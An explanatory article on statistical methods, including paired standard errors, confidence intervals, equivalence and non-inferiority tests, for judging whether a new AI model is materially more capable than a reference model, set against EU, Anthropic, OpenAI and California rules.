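# Statistical tests for deciding when a new AI model materially exceeds earlier ones

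## The question and the statistics it needs

Statistical tests for a jump in AI capability are methods for deciding from test scores whether a new AI model exceeds an earlier one by an amount that matters. The earlier model, called the reference model, is one whose risks have already been assessed by its developer or an outside body. Laws, codes of practice and company policies increasingly base duties on this comparison. A new model may need a fresh risk assessment if it is materially more capable than the reference model. Otherwise, its developer may be able to rely on the earlier assessment.

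The question usually comes up when a new language model scores slightly higher than an earlier one on the same benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Someone at the developer or a regulator then has to decide whether the gap is material. Published guidance doesn't always cover that step. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) as a guide for outside evaluators. It covers benchmark choice, prompts and grading, but leaves the interpretation of results out of its scope.

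### Detectable, large and risk-changing differences

People who call a new model "significantly better" may mean that the difference is detectable, that it is large, or that it changes the risk. These claims need different evidence.

A difference is detectable when chance alone would rarely produce a gap as big as the one observed. That depends on the amount of data as well as on the models. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, warns engineering students that with enough repeated runs any nonzero difference becomes "significant". With too little data, even a large difference can go undetected. In an example from Miller (2024), *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a fictional model called Galleon leads another, Dreadnought, by 2.5 percentage points on a mathematics test with 5,000 questions and trails it by 3.1 points on a programming test with 164. Only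 the mathematics gap is detectable.

Deciding whether an improvement is large requires a separate standard, which no statistical formula can supply. A three-point rise in accuracy from 60% to 63% removes about one error in thirteen, while a rise from 96% to 99% removes three errors in four.

A difference changes risk when the new model makes some serious harm possible, or noticeably more likely, compared with the reference model. Whether a difference in test scores does this depends partly on how the test relates to the real world. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science treats comparing models' capabilities and assessing the risk of misuse in cyberattacks as different reasons for running an evaluation, and it separates what a benchmark measures from whether the results carry over to real conditions. A small gain can matter a great deal, while a much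 larger gain on a test of school history might not change any risk. Suppose a harmful project takes ten independent steps and fails if any of them fails. A model that manages each step 90% of the time completes the project about 35% of the time, but at 95% per step it completes the project about 60% of the time.

Statistics can show whether a difference between models is detectable and put limits on its size. Judging what a difference of that size means for risk takes knowledge from outside the data. People use that knowledge to set a margin, the largest difference in capability they would still treat as immaterial, and they have to set it before they see the scores.

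### A score is an estimate

In an invented example, a reference model and a new model answer the same 500 questions. The reference model gets 300 right (60%) and the new model gets 315 right (63%).

| | Reference model right | Reference model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model right | 260 | 55 | 315 |
| New model wrong | 40 | 145 | 185 |
| Total | 300 | 200 | 500 |

Of the 95 questions on which the models differ, the new model answered 55 correctly and the reference model answered the other 40 correctly, so the new model leads by 15 questions, or 3 percentage points.

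The lead on these 500 questions is a fact, but whether it reflects greater ability is less certain. Miller proposes treating the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of similar questions. The score then estimates how the model would do on the whole population, and another draw of 500 would have given a somewhat different number. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, calls performance on the fixed questions benchmark accuracy and performance on the wider population generalized accuracy. Two models can differ detectably in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Decisions about capability nearly always concern generalized accuracy. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out an exception, which is that a sample of one is enough if a model solves an important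 open problem.

Scores also vary by chance because a language model can give different answers to the same question on different runs. Even so, many published scores carry no indication of uncertainty. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing evaluations, argues that the field has largely treated noisy estimates as exact measurements.

### Standard error and confidence interval

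The standard error describes how far an estimate typically lands from the true value, over imagined repetitions of the same test. For a single score it depends on the share of right answers, p, and the number of questions, n:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The reference model's standard error is √(0.60 × 0.40 / 500) = 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points. The new model's is almost the same.

The decision turns on the difference between the models, though, and that has a standard error of its own. Since both models answered the same questions, an analyst can score the new model's lead question by question: +1 on the 55 questions that only the new model got right, −1 on the 40 that only the reference model got right, and 0 on the other 405. The average of these 500 numbers is 15/500 = 0.03, the 3-point lead. Their variance, a measure of spread, is the average of their squares minus the square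 of their average:

variance = 95/500 − 0.03² = 0.1900 − 0.0009 = 0.1891

Dividing by the number of questions and taking the square root gives the paired standard error:

standard error of the difference = √(0.1891 / 500) = 0.0194, or about 1.9 points

If the analyst had ignored the pairing and treated the scores as coming from two separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would have been 3.1 points. These invented numbers are close to those from real tests. Wang compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and suggests a rule of thumb that on many benchmarks the paired standard error is about as big as the standard error of one model's score, which here would be 2.2 points.

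A confidence interval turns the standard error into a range. The analyst takes the estimate and goes up and down by a multiple of the standard error: 1.645 for a 90% interval, 1.96 for a 95% interval. For the 3-point lead:

- 90% interval: 3 ± 1.645 × 1.94, or −0.2 to 6.2 points
- 95% interval: 3 ± 1.96 × 1.94, or −0.8 to 6.8 points

So the data fit reasonably well with a new model that is no better, and equally well with one that is 6 points better, which is a wide range for a test with 500 questions.

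If a method for computing 95% confidence intervals were used validly many times, 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists 25 common misinterpretations, including the belief that one particular 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the truth. Another is comparing two separate intervals by eye. The reference model's 95% interval runs from about 56% to 64% and the new model's from about 59% to 67%, but this overlap doesn't show that the models perform equally well. Two intervals can overlap even when the difference is statistically significant, so the comparison should use the interval for the difference.

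### Hypotheses and p-values

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim that the data might contradict. In a superiority test, the null hypothesis is that the new model is no better than the reference model, and the alternative hypothesis is that it is better. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis and every other assumption behind the calculation were true.

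In the example, the lead is 3 / 1.94 = 1.55 standard errors. If the models were equally good, a lead at least this large would occur by chance about 6% of the time, so the p-value is about 0.06. Analysts conventionally reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05. The p-value here is slightly too high to conclude, by that rule, that the new model is better.

This test is one-sided because only a lead for the new model counts against the null hypothesis. A two-sided test, which would also count a lead for the old model, would give a p-value of about 0.12. Krishnamachari recommends two-sided tests unless the researcher had a strong reason to expect one direction and committed to it before seeing the data. Greenland and colleagues consider a one-sided p-value appropriate when the question concerns only one direction, as the question of whether a new model exceeds an old one does.

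An analyst can read the result of a one-sided test at the 5% level from one end of a 90% interval, without a separate calculation, because the interval leaves 5% of the probability beyond each end. If the lower end is above zero, the analyst can reject the claim that the new model is no better. Here the lower end is −0.2, just below zero, so the analyst cannot reject that claim. The upper end lets the analyst reject, also at the 5% level, any claim that the true lead is more than about 6.2 points.

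A p-value is calculated on the assumption that the models are equally good, so a p-value of 0.06 does not mean there is a 6% chance that they are. The calculation also assumes that nobody chose to present this benchmark because of its result, and a regulator who receives scores from a developer may be unable to check that.

The most harmful misreading here is to take "no significant difference" as "no material difference". A conventional test can provide evidence against its null hypothesis but not for it, as Halsey (2025) reminds biologists in *Saying 'no' with confidence*. In the example, the superiority test fails, but a true lead of 6 points remains possible. A developer who reported only the failed test would say nothing false but would leave out the more important fact that such a lead is possible.

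### Two kinds of error, and power

A test can go wrong in two ways. In a Type I error, or false alarm, the analyst declares the new model better when it is not. In a Type II error, or miss, the new model is better but the analyst fails to declare it so. The 5% level caps the rate of false alarms if the test's assumptions hold, but it does not cap the rate of misses, which depends on the amount of data and the size of the true difference.

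That arrangement suits a scientist who wants to avoid claiming false discoveries, but it suits a safety regulator less well. If a declared jump triggers a new risk assessment, a false alarm creates some unnecessary work for the developer, whereas a miss means a more capable model is released based on an assessment made for a weaker one. The conventional superiority test limits the rate of false alarms, but the rate of misses depends on how many questions the evaluator chooses to ask.

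Power is the probability that a test rejects the null hypothesis when that hypothesis is false, or one minus the rate of misses. In the example, the analyst can reject the null hypothesis only if the observed lead is at least about 3.2 points (1.645 × 1.94). That happens about 82% of the time if the new model's true advantage is 5 points, but only 46% of the time if it is 3 points.

Low power also makes evaluators disagree. Greenland and colleagues calculate that if two studies each have 80% power to find a real effect, there is still a 32% chance that one finds it and the other does not. If two evaluators each tested the models in the example on 500 fresh questions, and the true advantage were 3 points, they would reach opposite verdicts about half the time, even if neither made a mistake.

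Statistical power is useful for planning a comparison. Once the scores are in, a confidence interval is more useful because it gives the range of differences compatible with the data. The systematic review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* reports that people make fewer mistakes with estimates and intervals than with significance tests, and are less likely to state outright that an effect does or does not exist. They still tend to overstate how certain the interval is.

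### Why the tools come from drug trials

Drug regulators have published guidance on how to decide whether a new product differs from an old one by an amount that matters. When an effective treatment for a serious illness exists, it is often unethical to give patients a placebo, so companies compare the new drug with the existing one. According to the US Food and Drug Administration's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), such a trial aims to show that the new drug is "not materially worse than the control". With AI models the concern is that the new one is materially better, but the same logic applies. The FDA's guidance also distinguishes detectable differences from important ones. In one of its illustrations, a drug is detectably worse than the existing one but still passes, because the whole confidence interval for the difference stays within the loss that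 the regulator had agreed to tolerate. The FDA usually uses a 95% confidence interval, which corresponds to a one-sided test at 2.5% and is therefore stricter than a one-sided test at 5%. Under the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), published as a draft, a successful test does not automatically lead to a favourable decision, which also depends on the drug's safety and on how well the company planned and ran the trial.

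## Rules that compare a new model with an earlier one

Rules that compare a new AI model with an earlier one mostly rely on words such as "significantly" and "minor", and the developer usually decides what those words mean. Drug regulators, by contrast, expect a company to set, before a trial starts, how much worse a new drug may be than the drug it is tested against.

### The AI Act's definition

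The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning that the models' advanced capabilities could cause serious harm on a wide scale. A model falls into this group if it has high-impact capabilities, which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that "match or exceed" those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Their providers must assess and reduce the systemic risks. Providers of other general-purpose models have lighter duties, mainly about documentation and copyright.

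The definition contains no margin, so it covers a new model that equals the best existing one but not one that falls just short. If the most advanced model scores 80% on a test of 500 questions and a new model scores 79%, the gap is five questions, which chance could easily produce. Each new leading model also raises the level that later models have to match.

Lawmakers avoided much of this difficulty by adding a substitute measure that developers can calculate without testing the model. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of computing.

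### What can serve as a reference model

The comparison matters more in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025. Developers who sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. The Commission says the Code's Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies that provide the most advanced models.

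Before putting such a model on the EU market, a signatory must identify its systemic risks, analyse each one, decide whether the risks are acceptable and add safeguards if they are not. Appendix 2 of the chapter offers some relief if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". Signatories make this comparison separately for each systemic risk, so a new model could qualify for relief on harmful manipulation but not on cyberattacks. The Code lists four risks signatories must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

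Appendix 2.1 sets three conditions for a reference model:

- The model was on the market before the chapter's publication, or it has been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has received the report on it.
- The signatory knows enough about the model's design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards.
- The signatory has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

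The first condition allows an older model that was already in use to serve as the reference point, even if nobody has assessed it under the Code. The basis for treating such a model as safe is the third condition, that there are no known grounds for concern.

The second condition limits which companies' models a developer can use as the reference model. Under the Code, a developer is assumed to know enough about its own models. It is assumed to know enough about another company's model only if it has all the information needed for a full risk assessment, including the model's parameters (the numbers produced by training). Few companies give a competitor that much information, so the reference model will usually be one of the developer's own earlier models.

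### When a new model counts as similarly safe

Appendix 2.2 also has three conditions, and a new model must meet all of them.

The first condition is that, after working through the risks, the signatory must not reasonably foresee a "materially different" risk scenario, or way that harm could happen, for the new model. Test scores can't establish this on their own. For instance, if a developer enables a model to operate laboratory equipment, its scores on a written biology test may stay the same even though it could now contribute to harm in a new way.

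The second condition requires the new model's scores on relevant "light-weight benchmarks", which are quick and cheap to run, to be "all lower than or equal to (within a negligible margin of error)" those of the reference model. The tests must be at least state of the art. Requiring this of every score is demanding when there are many benchmarks, because a model that is no better overall may still score higher on one of them by luck.

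The phrase in brackets is harder to interpret. In statistics, a margin of error is half the width of a confidence interval, so it describes how imprecise a measurement is. In the 500-question example, the new model led by 3 points with a 95% margin of error of 3.8 points. That lead is within the margin of error, but few people would call a 3.8-point margin negligible. The drafters may have meant that the test must be precise, or that the lead must be tiny. It is also unclear whether a developer has to show that any increase is small or only that the data do not prove an increase.

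The appendix then relaxes the condition by letting signatories disregard "minor increases in capabilities" that cause no material increase in the systemic risk. This is similar to a margin, because some real improvements do not count. However, the exemption depends on risk rather than scores, and the Code has no formula for converting one into the other. A developer whose model scores 3 points higher therefore has to argue, from knowledge of the systemic risk, that the gain does not materially increase that risk.

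The third condition covers increases in risk that benchmarks might miss. There must be no known difference in the model's design, capabilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards that the signatory could reasonably foresee materially increasing risk, and no other reasonable grounds to believe that risk has materially increased. A model with identical scores but weaker safeguards could fail this condition. Because the first part covers only known differences, a developer who investigates less thoroughly will find fewer of them and can meet it more easily.

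Signatories must allow for uncertainty with "a sufficiently wide safety margin" when they assess the second and third conditions and when they judge how well they know the reference model. The Code mentions measurement error and missing information as possible sources of that uncertainty. The less a developer knows, the wider its margin should be, but the Code gives no width and no method for calculating one. It is also unclear whether the new model must score clearly below the reference model when a test is noisy, or whether the developer can allow for the noise in some other way.

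The appendix uses "margin" in two senses. The "margin of error" refers to uncertainty in the measurement, and the "safety margin" allows for what is not known. Neither is the margin used in a drug trial, which is the largest difference that still counts as immaterial. The FDA would expect a company to state that difference as a number, but the appendix describes it only as "minor increases".

In the same chapter, the drafters specified time periods but left signatories to decide how large a difference in capability is permitted. Signatories have five business days to give the AI Office a new version of their safety framework, and they must normally review that framework every 12 months. At least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations.

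The Code generally treats all versions of a model together, including versions with different tools or fewer safeguards. When signatories compare models, however, "model" means a single version, so they have to choose which version of the new model to compare with which version of the old one. This choice affects the result. For example, comparing a new model without tools to an old model with them would understate the improvement.

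### What a qualifying model is spared

If a new model counts as similarly safe or safer, the signatory does not need independent outside experts to evaluate it for that risk. Signatories must publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports when this is needed to reduce risks, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* lists similarly safe or safer models as an exception.

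To claim the exemption, the developer must still identify risks to check the first condition and run benchmarks to check the second. Outside evaluation is required in addition to the developer's internal evaluations, so the exemption leaves the internal ones in place. The developer mainly avoids outside scrutiny, based on a comparison it made itself. If that comparison is wrong, the exemption removes one of the checks that might have caught the error.

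A signatory can also lose the exemption later. If the reference model turns out not to have been safe, the signatory has six months to find another that qualifies or to complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. This appendix does not require the signatory to take the new model off the market in the meantime.

The Code uses a looser comparison for a company's safety framework as a whole. A signatory must review its framework early if it has reasonable grounds to believe the framework is no longer adequate, for example because a model has developed "materially changed capabilities". Companies have to turn such language into their own procedures. METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI models, published a template for company frameworks that draws mainly on the Code and has a section on similarly safe or safer models.

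### Company policies

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, once had the most explicit rule. Under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), staff first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo a comprehensive assessment. If it was, the company had to test it thoroughly for dangerous capabilities; otherwise, no further testing was required.

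Anthropic counted a model as notably more capable if it showed at least a fourfold improvement in "Effective Compute" on automated tests in areas relevant to risk, or if six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other ways of getting more out of a model had accumulated. It measured the second criterion in calendar time because it had no metric for the effect of such improvements.

Effective Compute expresses a gain in performance as the increase in training computation that would have produced the same gain. Suppose, in an invented example, that scores on a test rise by 5 points each time a developer uses ten times as much computation. The gain equivalent to a fourfold increase is then:

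5 × log₁₀(4) = 3.0 points

The 3-point lead in the 500-question example would therefore be right at the trigger. But its 95% interval, −0.8 to 6.8 points, converts in the same way to a range from about 0.7 to about 23 times the reference model's computation. Anthropic planned to use a weighted combination of datasets, which should be less noisy than one test of this size, and it described the measurement of Effective Compute as an open research question. But the policy didn't state how sure the company had to be that a model was below the threshold.

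The same policy was stricter once a model was undergoing comprehensive testing. Anthropic then had to show that the model was far enough below a dangerous level of capability, or else act as though the model had reached that level. The policy had no similar rule for uncertainty in the preliminary comparison, which decided whether a model would undergo comprehensive testing.

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Under version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect that July, the company publishes a risk analysis when it releases a model that it determines is "significantly more capable" than all the models whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. For models used only inside the company, the trigger is risk rather than capability. Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis after determining that an internal model could pose risks, from misalignment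 or from automating research, that "significantly exceed" those of the models it has already analysed. The policy gives no figure for either phrase, so both comparisons rest on the company's judgement.

Wrongly deciding that a new model is not significantly more capable has less serious consequences under this version than under version 2.2, because Anthropic also publishes a general risk report covering every publicly available model every three to six months. The mistake therefore only delays the analysis. Under version 2.2, a model that fell below the trigger could go without thorough testing until six months of improvements had built up.

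Anthropic has made other commitments that depend on comparing a new model with an earlier one. When it released Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a report on the risk of sabotage for every later frontier model "clearly exceeding" Opus 4.5's capabilities, and it published one for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In November 2026 the company adopted an experimental waiting period. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making future models more capable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the company's chief executive describes its voluntary measures as first steps that it hopes to formalize.

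The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers new frontier models by default, and covers incremental updates if they bring an unexpectedly significant gain in capability. The comparison therefore depends partly on what the company expected. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as of 2025, uses alert thresholds, which are scores on early-warning tests that indicate a model may reach a dangerous level of capability before the next round of testing. These thresholds compare a model with a fixed level rather than with an earlier model. Progress between models still matters, because the company has to set the thresholds low enough to allow for any improvement before it tests again.

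### American state law

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have started to turn company frameworks of this kind into legal requirements. SB 53, passed in 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. A new model needs a report even if it barely improves on the last, so comparison with an earlier model matters only for modified versions.

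The law does not define "substantially modified", but it requires large developers to explain in their published frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial enough to need a report. Each company therefore writes its own test, and because the test is published, outsiders can hold the company to it.

These rules differ in what they compare and in who decides:

| Rule | What is compared | With what | How much is too much | Who must show or decide it | Error rate stated |
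|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 3(64) | Capabilities | The most advanced models | Equality is enough | Provider and Commission | None |
| European Commission Code, Appendix 2.2 | Risk scenarios, benchmark scores and known characteristics | A safe reference model | More than a "negligible margin of error", unless the increase is minor and adds no material risk | Developer | None |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025, replaced) | Automated test results and elapsed time | The last comprehensively assessed model | 4 times Effective Compute, or six months of improvements | Developer | None |
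| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026), released models | Capability | All models with published risk analyses | "Significantly more capable" | Developer | None |
| OpenAI, April 2025, incremental updates | Capability | The existing model and the company's expectations | An unexpectedly significant gain | Developer | None |
| California's SB 53 | Extent of modification | The existing version of the model | "Substantially modified" | Developer, by a published method | None |

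The last column matters because a threshold alone does not determine how often a rule gives the wrong answer. Two developers could apply the same fourfold trigger to the same model, with one treating it as met only if there is strong evidence that the model is above it, and the other treating it as met unless there is strong evidence that the model is below it. On noisy data they would often reach opposite decisions, and both could claim to have followed the policy.

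### Expert judgement or fixed criteria

Anthropic moved away from fixed criteria after trying them. Its first policy, from 2023, required a buffer between the models it tested and a dangerous level of capability, equivalent to six times the computation. The company dropped that figure in 2024 because, by its account, the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine the right size for the buffer. It also lengthened the interval between assessments from three months to six because it found that the shorter interval led staff to prioritise frequent testing over better testing. Anthropic also reasoned that tests fixed in advance may miss new risks and that the most accurate tests change often.

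By version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) had found pre-set capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". In biology, for example, its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But these passes did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic then supported a large trial in a real laboratory, but the results remained ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

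This is good evidence that a single number cannot settle whether a model is dangerous, but weaker evidence against fixed criteria for comparing two models. Many facts outside the test affect whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Comparing how many of the same 500 questions two models answer correctly is a much narrower problem, and statistics can put limits on the size of the difference. Part of Anthropic's difficulty still applies to such comparisons. If both models answer nearly every question correctly, the test can't be used to measure how far apart they are, and a rule based on it would lead to a finding of no material difference even if there were one.

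One objection to leaving the decision to experts is that nobody outside the company can check a criterion it has not stated. If Anthropic decides that a model is not "significantly more capable", a reader who disagrees cannot show that the decision broke the policy. Anthropic acknowledges in version 3.4 that organisations may have very different views of good risk assessment, and it concludes that outside bodies should eventually judge developers' safety arguments. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes flexibility as the new policy's fundamental design principle and considers the change from the old policy a breach of promises that people had relied on.

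Anthropic's own history shows that a numerical limit makes breaches easier to identify. In a review of its first year under the policy, the company reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. The delay did little harm, but staff could identify it as a breach because the policy set a deadline. They could not identify a breach of "significantly more capable" in the same way. Roughly once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures, but that review does not cover the substance of its decisions. The policy requires outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out important information, or if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for one. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, calls "highly capable" a very high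 bar.

Anthropic's recent decision about its threshold for automated AI research shows how far judgement can depart from test results. A doubling in the pace of AI progress is one way to reach that threshold. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) recounts how Anthropic stated in a financial filing on November 10, 2026 that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, the published assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had concluded that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other about the direction of the company's research. Here judgement led to the more cautious answer, and sooner than a test of the current model would have. But outsiders cannot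 tell how much more or less evidence would have changed that answer.

A rule can also combine fixed criteria with expert judgement, as version 2.2 did. Anthropic had to carry out a comprehensive assessment if a model reached either numerical trigger. The officer responsible for the policy could also order an assessment of a model below both triggers, but the policy gave that officer no power to waive the assessment if a model had reached either trigger. Experts could therefore respond to a danger that the tests had missed, while anyone with the test results could check whether the company had met its minimum obligation. Such a rule would still need a stated margin and error tolerance. Otherwise, the developer could choose how to treat noise after seeing the scores.

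## Testing for a jump and testing for its absence

Tests on noisy data rarely reject the null hypothesis, so the choice of null hypothesis often decides the outcome. A rule for new AI models can take as its null hypothesis either that nothing important has changed or that something has.

### The hypotheses

D is the new model's true advantage over the reference model in generalized accuracy, in percentage points, and is negative if the new model is worse. M is the margin, set to 5 points only for illustration. The table shows five tests applied to the invented 500-question example, in which the new model leads by 3 points with a standard error of 1.94 points. H₀ is the null hypothesis and H₁ is the alternative.

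| Test | H₀ | H₁ | p-value | Has the analyst shown H₁ at the 5% level? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superiority | D ≤ 0 | D > 0 | 0.06 | No |
| Superiority by margin | D ≤ M | D > M | 0.85 | No |
| Non-inferiority | D ≤ −M | D > −M | 0.00002 | Yes |
| Non-exceedance | D ≥ M | D < M | 0.15 | No |
| Equivalence | D ≤ −M or D ≥ M | −M < D < M | 0.15 | No |

Each p-value depends on how far the observed lead is from the edge of the null hypothesis, measured in standard errors. In the superiority-by-margin test the edge is 5 points, so the observed lead of 3 points is (3 − 5) / 1.94 = −1.03 standard errors from it. If the true advantage were exactly 5 points, a lead of 3 or more would occur 85% of the time, so this result is no evidence that the advantage is larger than 5. The non-exceedance test uses the same distance but the opposite tail. With a true advantage of exactly 5 points, a lead of 3 or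 less would occur 15% of the time, which is too often to rule out an advantage of that size.

The analyst can read the same results directly from the 90% interval, −0.2 to 6.2 points. It includes zero, so the analyst has not shown that the new model is better. It also includes 5, so the analyst has shown neither a material jump nor the absence of one. The analyst can conclude only that the new model is not more than 5 points worse, which matters little to a regulator worried about new capabilities.

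### Two one-sided tests

The equivalence test grew out of the regulation of generic drugs. A company that wants to sell a copy of an existing medicine has to show that the body absorbs about as much of the copy as of the original, and about as quickly, a property called bioequivalence. One early method, the power approach, began with an ordinary test for a difference. If the test found none, and the study had at least 80% power to detect a 20% difference, the company could claim equivalence.

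In 1987 Donald Schuirmann, a statistician at the FDA, compared the power approach with a procedure called two one-sided tests, or TOST. He showed that a product with only a trivial difference could fail under the power approach if the study was very precise, because the difference would be statistically significant. Under TOST, such a product becomes more likely to pass as the study becomes more precise.

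For the 500-question example, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Before seeing the scores, the analyst fixes the margin at 5 points.
2. The analyst tests the null hypothesis that the new model is at least 5 points worse. The lead is (3 + 5) / 1.94 = 4.12 standard errors above −5, and the p-value is 0.00002.
3. The analyst tests the null hypothesis that the new model is at least 5 points better. The lead is (5 − 3) / 1.94 = 1.03 standard errors below 5, and the p-value is 0.15.
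4. The analyst declares equivalence only if both p-values are below 0.05. Here the second is too high.

The risk of wrongly declaring the models equivalent is still at most 5% when the analyst runs both tests at the 5% level. The new model cannot be both at least 5 points worse and at least 5 points better, so at most one of the null hypotheses is true, and the analyst would have to reject that one to reach a false verdict. Checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −5 and 5 gives the same answer. With 500 questions, the new model would have passed if its lead had been below about 1.8 points.

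Drug regulators apply TOST to ratios. For most generic drugs, the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the copy's average absorption to the original's must lie between 0.80 and 1.25. Because 0.80 is 1 divided by 1.25, the rule gives the same result whichever product comes first in the ratio.

AI researchers have begun to use TOST. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight language models 1,037 questions from American law school admission tests under three styles of prompt. An ordinary test found no significant effect of the prompt on any model, but TOST with a margin of 2 points revealed differences between the models. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 passed all nine of their comparisons, while two small models with accuracies of roughly 57% and 63% passed none of theirs. The small models' scores varied too much for 1,037 questions to rule out a 2-point effect.

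The passes also need careful interpretation. GPT-5 answered almost 99% of the questions correctly, so a 2-point drop would nearly triple its errors but still be within the margin.

Two scores can also be judged equivalent when the difference between them is detectable. *NOLLI* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared how well models solve the same kinds of puzzle in English and in Korean, and found the languages equivalent within a margin of 10 points set in advance. One of the models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored 49.5% in English and 44.5% in Korean, on 2,400 puzzles in each language. A rough calculation puts the 90% interval for that gap at about 2.6 to 7.4 points. The model is therefore almost certainly better in English, but by an amount the researchers had decided in advance to treat as small. With a margin of 5 points, which falls inside that interval, the same data would not have shown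 whether the gap was small enough to count as equivalence.

For a rule about capability, the equivalence test is stricter than necessary. A new model that was much weaker than the reference model would fail it, even though weakness creates no new danger. The non-exceedance test omits the lower half of TOST and checks only whether the new model could be materially better. Equivalence testing is better for checking that two versions of a test, such as an old and a new scoring program, give interchangeable results.

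### Non-inferiority trials

The non-exceedance test is a mirror image of the drug regulators' non-inferiority test. The FDA's null hypothesis is that the new drug is worse than the existing one by at least a margin M, or C − T ≥ M, where C is the effect of the existing drug and T is the effect of the new one. The new drug passes if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for C − T is below M. EMA, the European regulator, likewise requires the whole interval to lie on the correct side of the margin.

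One of the FDA's examples is the trial of reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. The company compared it with an older drug, streptokinase, and had to rule out an increase in deaths of 1.05 percentage points. It did not have to show that reteplase saved at least as many lives. The confidence interval excluded a 1.05-point increase, and the FDA approved the drug.

Researchers once called non-inferiority trials "clinical equivalence trials". The FDA now avoids that term because a new drug much better than the old one is non-inferior but not equivalent. The FDA also says that a successful trial rarely justifies calling two drugs equivalent or similar.

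ICH E9, a 1998 guideline on statistics in clinical trials that regulators in Europe, Japan and the United States agreed on, says that it is inappropriate to conclude equivalence or non-inferiority from a non-significant test for a difference. Krishnamachari gives computer scientists the same advice. In his example, the makers of a lightweight scheduling program want to show that its delay is within 2% of a heavier program's. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −1.1% to 1.4%, which is within that margin, so they can make the claim.

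Non-inferiority tests between AI models usually serve to justify using a cheaper or more open model. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom (2026) studied models that choose among options supplied by the user. He measured how many labelled examples an open model called Laya needed in several subject areas to show that it was not materially worse than Jev, a model available only through its maker's service. It needed between 250 and 8,000, except on one dataset of factual claims, where no number he tried was enough. As in a drug trial, he treated Laya as materially worse until the data showed otherwise.

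ICH E10, a companion guideline on choosing what to compare a drug with, explains that finding a small difference proves nothing if the trial could not have distinguished a good drug from a useless one. Collecting more data does not fix this. Regulators call the ability to detect a difference of a given size assay sensitivity. The FDA has warned in its rules since 1985 that similar results can mean "either that both drugs were effective or that neither was effective".

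### Reading the verdict from the interval

The 90% interval and the margin are enough to determine each verdict at the one-sided 5% level. The intervals below are invented, except the one from the 500-question example, and the margin is again 5 points.

| Position of the 90% interval | Example, in points | Better? | Material jump? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entirely above the margin | 6 to 10 | Yes | Yes | Materially better |
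| Above 0, crossing the margin | 1 to 8 | Yes | Unknown | Better, by an unknown amount |
| Between 0 and the margin | 1 to 4 | Yes | No | Statistically better but immaterially so |
| Crossing both 0 and the margin | −0.2 to 6.2 | Unknown | Unknown | Inconclusive |
| Crossing 0, inside both margins | −2 to 3 | Unknown | No | Equivalent |
| Crossing 0, with the lower end below −5 | −7 to 2 | Unknown | No | Not materially better, possibly much worse |
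| Entirely below 0 | −8 to −1 | No | No | Worse |

A conventional report that gives only a superiority test result covers just the "Better?" column. It would label both the interval from −0.2 to 6.2 and the interval from −2 to 3 "no significant difference", although only the second rules out a material jump. It would also report a significant improvement for the interval from 1 to 4, where the improvement is too small to matter.

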